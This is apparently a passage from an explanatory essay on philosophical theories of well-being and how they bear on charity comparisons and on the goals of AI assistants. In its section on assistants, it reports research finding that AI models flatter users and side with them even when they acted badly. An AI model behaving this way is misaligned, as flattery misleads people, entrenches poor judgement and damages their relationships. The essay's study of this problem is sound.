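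Perfectionism can also change what counts as a benefit. In a case from William Lauinger, people belittle you behind your back and a friend defends you. A list theorist seems committed to saying that this act of friendship benefits you, even if it never affects you. Lauinger thinks it doesn't benefit you, because it involves none of your capacities, and he thinks only a perfectionist version of the list theory can explain why. Reichlin replies that you do benefit, since a friend who kept quiet would only have been pretending to be your friend.

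Reichlin tries to do without perfectionism, partly because many versions of it rely on a disputed metaphysical theory of human nature and a single ideal of how to live. He proposes that the items on the list are all desirable, which for him means that they meet five conditions:

1. Most people want them most of the time.
2. Most people who get them are glad of them, even if they didn't want them before.
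3. The satisfaction they bring lasts.
4. People who have overlooked the benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss them badly when they lose them.

Reichlin argues that friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health meet all five conditions. Pleasure may not, because it is often fleeting, and he leaves out virtue because it too often fails to make people happy. These conditions make the list less arbitrary. They also reduce the worry about alienation, since most people would come to like what is on it. But Reichlin admits that someone might never come to like one of the goods, and he still thinks it would make her life better. It is also unclear whether the conditions explain why friendship is good or are only signs that it is.

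### Parfit's combined theory

Parfit ended the appendix with a proposal that might combine what is most plausible in the competing theories. He began with an argument that had persuaded some hedonists. They imagined someone who has knowledge, engages in rational activity and is aware of beauty, but who does not enjoy these things and has no desire at all for them to continue. They judged that these things would not be good for her, and concluded that when such things are good for someone, all the value comes from that person's liking them.

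Parfit objected that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If it isn't, two things could have little or no value separately but great value together. Well-being might then consist of having knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and awareness of beauty, while strongly wanting these things. Philosophers now call this a hybrid theory. On this view, each side mistook a necessary condition of a good life for a sufficient one.

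Parfit gave no formula, but we can illustrate the idea by inventing two scores for each thing, one for its objective worth and one for how much the person wants it. We can then either multiply the scores or add them.

| | Worth | Wanting | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge she doesn't care about | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Knowledge she wants | 8 | 5 | 40 | 13 |
| Counting grass, which she wants to do | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

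Knowledge she doesn't want contributes nothing to her well-being if we multiply, but 8 if we add. The table also shows what is wrong with the hedonists' argument. Taking away the wanting reduces the 40 to zero, which makes it look as if the wanting had supplied all the value. But taking away the worth of the knowledge also reduces it to zero, so the same reasoning would give all the credit to the knowledge.

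The premise about wholes also applies to the order of events in a life. Clark describes two lives with the same goods and bads in opposite orders, one going from success to failure and the other from failure to success. Some philosophers judge the second life better. If they are right, the value of a life is not just the sum of the values of its parts.

The hybrid theory fits many people's judgements about P, Q and R, because only P has both real achievements and enjoyment. But strict multiplication seems to undervalue Q's life, since it implies that a lifetime of bliss in the machine is worth nothing to her if everything she enjoys there is worthless. Parfit left room for a milder version by allowing that each ingredient might have a little value without the other. His examples are also all goods. Pain is harder to fit into the theory, since on his own account it seems to be bad simply because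 we dislike it.

Heathwood calls the hybrid theory promising, but doubts that it will satisfy people who share Railton's worry. The theory ensures that nothing is good for a person unless she cares about it, but it also implies that the thing she cares about most may do her little or no good if it isn't on the list. The grass-counter, for example, loves his work, but on this theory it does him no good. Someone who thinks that our attitudes determine what is good for us will find this almost as alienating as a plain objective list.

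Parfit did not endorse the hybrid theory or any of the others. He wrote that he would not attempt an answer, though Heathwood suspects he liked the hybrid best. In later work Parfit discussed the role of well-being in morality, but he never again examined in the same depth what well-being consists of.

### Are there really three kinds of theory?

Fletcher's distinction between listing and explaining also raises a problem for Parfit's classification. Hedonism and the objective list theory identify which things are good for us, while the desire-fulfilment theory explains why things are good for us. A hedonist could therefore hold that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us and that it is good for us because we want it.

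Preference-Hedonism is close to this. It belongs partly to two classes, since it counts only experiences but appeals to what people want. Fletcher still thinks it is an objective list with one item. Even if pleasure is a sensation together with a desire for it, hedonism implies that the combination is good for the ascetic, who wishes he had no such desires.

Clark calls the objective list class an "everything else bin" for theories that don't fit the other two. Even so, it has no obvious place for some theories, such as those that equate well-being with a kind of life satisfaction. Heathwood, by contrast, thinks Parfit's three classes cover nearly every theory if we understand each class broadly.

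In *Classifying theories of welfare*, Woodard (2012) proposes replacing the three classes with two classifications. To sort theories about which things are good for us, he asks whether only experiences count and whether only the fulfilment of desires counts. His two questions give four groups, and the theories discussed so far fall into them roughly as follows.

| | Only fulfilled desires count | Other things can count |
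|---|---|---|
| Only experiences count | Preference-Hedonism | Narrow Hedonism |
| Other things can count | Success Theory, Parfit's hybrid | Objective list theories |

Woodard then sorts explanations of why these things are good. An explanation may appeal only to the person's attitudes, to objective values, or to neither, as when someone cites facts about biological function. There may also be no general explanation. Combining these four options with the four groups gives sixteen possible positions, though some may be unattractive.

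Like Crisp, Woodard thinks that a hedonist can consistently hold, as Mill did, that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. But the hedonist probably can't explain this by people's attitudes alone, since Mill's higher pleasures are supposed to be better whether or not the person agrees. She would need to appeal to objective value, as a list theorist does.

Parfit's three classes remain the usual ones, including in surveys. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked philosophers about theories of well-being as well as the experience machine. PhilPeople gives the results, with 967 people answering:

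| Accept or lean towards | Share |
|---|---|
| Objective list | 53.2% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% |
| Other | 24.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because people could choose more than one answer. If we count only those who chose a single theory, the objective list still leads with 50.0 per cent, against 15.1 for desire satisfaction and 10.1 for hedonism. But the survey did not offer a hybrid theory, so someone who agreed with Parfit's closing proposal could have chosen the objective list, two theories together, or "other". The figures therefore don't show how many philosophers think a good thing also has to appeal to the person who has it.

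## Does the choice of theory change what charities or AI systems should aim at?

Effective altruists use evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some of them compare very different charities, such as one that campaigns for better conditions for chickens and one that treats depressed people. To do that, they need some account of what benefits a chicken or a person. A chicken can feel pain, but it probably has little that an objective list theorist would call knowledge or achievement. If such things make up much of a good life, people may have far more to gain and lose than chickens do.

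### Tortured Tim

Rethink Priorities, a research group, estimated the welfare ranges of various animals. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states of well-being that a being can be in at a time. The estimates assume hedonism. In the group's *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, the philosopher Bob Fischer tries to work out how much they would change on an objective list theory that also counts goods such as friendship, love, knowledge and meaningful work.

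Fischer imagines Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical pain but still has friends, knowledge and practical skills. He thinks these goods can't make Tim's state good overall. If they did, living through one more day of torture would be better for Tim than dying a day sooner, as long as his other goods stayed the same.

Fischer assumes that well-being can go as far above zero as below it, so if the worst pain is −5, the greatest pleasure is +5. Tim starts at −5. If his other goods leave him below zero, they must be worth less than 5, so adding them increases the human range from 10 units to at most 15.

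Fischer then notes that torture may destroy some of Tim's goods, such as his autonomy. If Tim keeps only half of them, that half is worth less than 5, so the full set could be worth up to 10. There may also be bads other than pain, such as being violated, which Fischer supposes are as large as the goods.

| What counts | Worst | Best | Range | Compared with hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | −5 | +5 | 10 | 1 |
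| Other goods, if Tim keeps them all | −5 | +10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Other goods, if he keeps half | −5 | +15 | 20 | 2 |
| Other bads too | −15 | +15 | 30 | 3 |

Fischer suspects even a factor of 3 is too high, because Tim's state seems nowhere near neutral, but to be cautious he allows for a factor of 10. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is 0.1 of a human's under hedonism. If the objective list triples the human's range and adds nothing to the chicken's, the chicken's range falls to about 0.03 of a human's. With the cautious factor of 10, it falls to 0.01.

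Giving less weight to a chicken's life may not be enough to change a donor's priorities. The funder Open Philanthropy once estimated that, if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's, corporate campaigns for chickens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. If the chicken's year matters only 0.1 times as much, the campaigns still do about 1,000 times as much good. At 0.03 they do about 300 times as much, and at 0.01 about 100 times.

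An objective list theorist could reject several of Fischer's premises, though some rejections would make little difference. For example, they could hold that the worst pain is much worse than the greatest pleasure is good. Even if pleasure added nothing to the hedonic range, the same steps would give a factor of 5 instead of 3. Fischer also assumes that one theory is true of every creature. If chickens have their own list of goods, the gap between them and us could shrink.

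The step from 2 to 3 has a gap. Torture involves several of the bads on Parfit's list, including the loss of liberty and dignity, and these help to keep Tim's well-being below zero. His goods could therefore be worth more than Fischer allows. If there are ten equal goods and ten equal bads, and Tim has five of the goods and four of the bads, the factor is 11. Fischer could close the gap by having Tim suffer from an agonising illness instead of being tortured.

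The assumption that we can add up the parts of Tim's life is harder to repair. On Parfit's combined theory, friendship and knowledge might be worth a great deal to someone who enjoys them and very little to someone in agony. Tim's misery would then be almost no evidence of how much these goods add to a happy life. Fischer allows for the loss of half the goods, but if torture removes nearly all their value, his method sets no useful limit. A list theorist of this kind could accept everything Fischer says about Tim and still think that humans have a vastly larger welfare range than chickens.

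### Asking people about their lives

Affect surveys ask people how they feel, for example by having them divide the previous day into episodes and recall their mood in each. Life satisfaction surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) matches affect with hedonism and life satisfaction with global desires.

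The same things usually raise or lower both life satisfaction and affect, but a high income raises life satisfaction more. The two measures can also give very different results for a country. *The elephant in the bednet*, by Plant, McGuire and Dupret, reports that average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3 out of 10, yet 90 per cent of Rwandans call themselves happy or very happy.

Policymakers tend to prefer life satisfaction as a measure of well-being, and the British Treasury uses it as its main one. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, asks which theory could justify treating it as the ideal measure. Hedonism can't justify this, because feeling satisfied with your life is only one pleasant state among many. The justification has to be that each person is the authority on how their own life is going. Plant argues that this view is the same as Parfit's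 global desire theory, since people can only judge how their lives are going by comparing them with how they want them to go overall.

Daniel Haybron distinguished the desire theory from the life satisfaction theory by saying that a fulfilled desire is a state of the world, while satisfaction is an attitude. Plant replies that each theory can take either form. On Heathwood's version of the desire theory, believing that you are getting what you want is enough. L. W. Sumner, the best-known defender of the life satisfaction theory, denies that someone's life is going well if she is satisfied only because she doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful.

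Plant then raises two objections to the theory. One is that it makes well-being whimsical. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and today you decide that all that matters is being King of England. Your well-being has fallen from the maximum to the minimum, though only your opinion has changed. A defender could require that people sincerely hold their standards. But then life would go badly for a gay man who can't shake off a childhood belief that homosexuality is wrong, even though he wishes he could stop believing it.

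Plant also objects that the life satisfaction theory leaves out infants and many animals because they can't judge their lives as a whole, so it implies that setting a dog on fire is not bad for the dog. On this theory, a chicken's share of a human's welfare range is zero, rather than 0.03 or 0.01. Fischer's factor of 10 therefore applies only to theories on which chickens have well-being.

Plant still thinks life satisfaction surveys are useful, since their scores probably reflect something important about how well people's lives are going. But he knew of no study that examined how priorities would change if decision-makers used a different measure.

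### Bednets or therapy?

Other philosophical choices can make a large difference even when everyone uses the same measure. Plant and colleagues compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor families. They counted benefits in WELLBYs (well-being-adjusted life years), each equal to a one-point rise in life satisfaction for one year. In their 2022 figures, $1,000 bought 77 WELLBYs through therapy and 8 through cash.

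The value of bednets is harder to fix, because most of it comes from saving lives. It depends on the neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone. It also depends on what makes death bad. On the simplest account, deprivationism, death is bad because it takes away the well-being that the person would have had. Bednets prevent one death for about $3,000, and the person saved can expect 50 more years at an average score of 4.95. If the neutral point is 0, the calculation is:

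50 × 4.95 ≈ 247 WELLBYs per life, or about 83 per $1,000

Sparing families grief and raising later incomes adds about 7, for a total of 90, so bednets do better than therapy. If the neutral point is 5, the extra years have slightly negative value, and therapy is more than ten times as good as bednets.

There is little evidence about where the neutral point lies. The estimate was about 2 in a survey of 75 people in the UK and 0.56 in a survey of 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The same formula gives bednets roughly 56 WELLBYs per $1,000 with the UK estimate and 80 with the other, which is enough to reverse the ranking of bednets and therapy.

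Changing the account of death matters as much. On the time-relative interest account, an infant loses less by dying than an older child does, because the infant has weaker psychological connections to her future self. Therapy is then between 1.1 and 12.5 times better in every case that Plant and colleagues tested. On the Epicurean view, death is not bad for the person who dies, and therapy is about 12 times better.

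The institute has since revised its estimate for StrongMinds, and the ranking also depends on that estimate. On deprivationism, the 2022 figures make bednets and therapy equal at a neutral point of about 0.7. If therapy were half as effective, they would be equal at a neutral point of about 3.

Parfit's three theories bear on these questions but don't settle them. A Success Theorist has a reason to reject Epicureanism, since death can frustrate desires about one's own life. Hedonism has a natural neutral point, where pleasure and pain balance, but a life satisfaction scale doesn't mark that point. The comparison also treats an improvement in depression or anxiety as equivalent to an improvement in life satisfaction of the same size, with size measured relative to how much scores usually vary. Plant and colleagues worry that this may not be justified. If it isn't, a hedonist and a life satisfaction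 theorist could disagree about how much good therapy does.

### What an assistant learns from ratings

Developers of AI assistants have mostly relied on a different measure, people's stated preferences. In a common training method, raters compare two replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when someone can judge a reply on the spot, as with code. It works less well for advice about a marriage or a career, where the most welcome answer may not be the most helpful. In Parfit's terms, the ratings capture local desires, like the addict's craving each morning, and may miss what the person wants for her life as a whole.

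One likely result is sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases.

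Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies were 25 to 62 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. The effects on their judgement were smallest in the live chats.

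The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also measured willingness to make amends rather than well-being. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good can say that a person who fails to repair a friendship is worse off, while a hedonist would need to know how she feels later.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured well-being in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with about 60 per cent of the hobby group. But their well-being was no higher than the hobby group's, and immediately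 after the conversation they had felt slightly worse.

Anderson and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that people take AI advice without benefiting from it. But every participant talked to the chatbot, so the trial supports a narrower claim, that one conversation about a problem did no more good than one about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues also combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and other aspects of well-being into a single score. That makes sense for a general trial, but we can't tell from it whether advice helped by one theory's standard and failed by another's.

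### Flattery and paternalism

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant does what they ask (a concierge), thinks with them (a collaborator) or challenges them (a coach). If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. Training could reward conversations that lead to less regret or more progress towards a goal. For example, someone who keeps asking what a lover's silence means may like being told each time that the lover is probably just busy, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship.

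They don't commit to one theory, but choosing a measure can mean assuming one. A lack of regret doesn't show that someone chose well, as with *King Lear* and the party, and an assistant that learned to reduce regret might just reconcile people to whatever they had chosen. Anderson and colleagues also suggest using an established life satisfaction questionnaire, but an assistant could raise a user's score by persuading her to expect less from life. On a life satisfaction theory this would benefit her, while a hedonist would ask whether she felt any better and an objective list theorist would ask whether she had given up something worthwhile.

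*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It describes hedonist, desire-based and objective list theories, and adds perfectionism as a fourth family. It declines to choose among them, on the grounds that the different goods support one another. Developing virtues, for example, helps people achieve their goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. The paper proposes that users and communities decide for themselves what flourishing means, so that an assistant gives guidance they have agreed to and doesn't impose someone else's goals.

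This is easiest to apply when the theories agree. If the grass-counter asks his AI assistant for help with counting, the assistant has to decide whether and how often to mention applied mathematics. A list theorist can respect his autonomy and leave the final decision to him without thinking that his decision is the best one for him.

Consent protects people from flattery less than it first appears to. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", and people who think they are already getting an impartial view have little reason to switch on a coach. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can steer people even when a mode is optional. Still, an assistant that openly disagrees and gives its reasons seems less worrying than one that flatters, because the user can recognise the disagreement and reject it.

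AI companies address some of the same concerns in their guidelines. In the 2025 revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that assistants should help users without flattering them. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, which is close to an informed-desire standard.

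### What humanity would want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a goal for superintelligent AI that resembles Sidgwick's formula for one person's good but applies to all of humanity. Under this proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had longer to reflect, and would act on those wishes where they agreed.

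It therefore seems open to Sobel's objections to ideal advisors. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson summarise those objections in their LessWrong essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, and suggest that one form of it may escape them. An AI needs a way to find out what is good for a person, but that method doesn't have to explain what makes it good. Many possible idealised versions of the person could vote, as in a parliament, so no single advisor would need to have lived every life. But someone would still have to decide which versions get a vote. Laukkonen and colleagues are more cautious than Yudkowsky, and don't assume that enough reflection would make people's ideas of flourishing converge.

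In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues questioned the use of preferences as the target, arguing that preferences are too thin to represent human values, some of which we can't rank on a single scale, and that preferences alone don't tell us which of them an AI should act on. They proposed that an assistant instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. We expect a doctor to meet professional standards as well as satisfy patients, and those standards don't depend on first settling what well-being is.

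The three theories also bear on whether AI systems could have well-being of their own. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing systems may have well-being even if they aren't conscious, because on some accounts of the mind such a system can have desires that are fulfilled or frustrated, or can acquire knowledge and achieve things.
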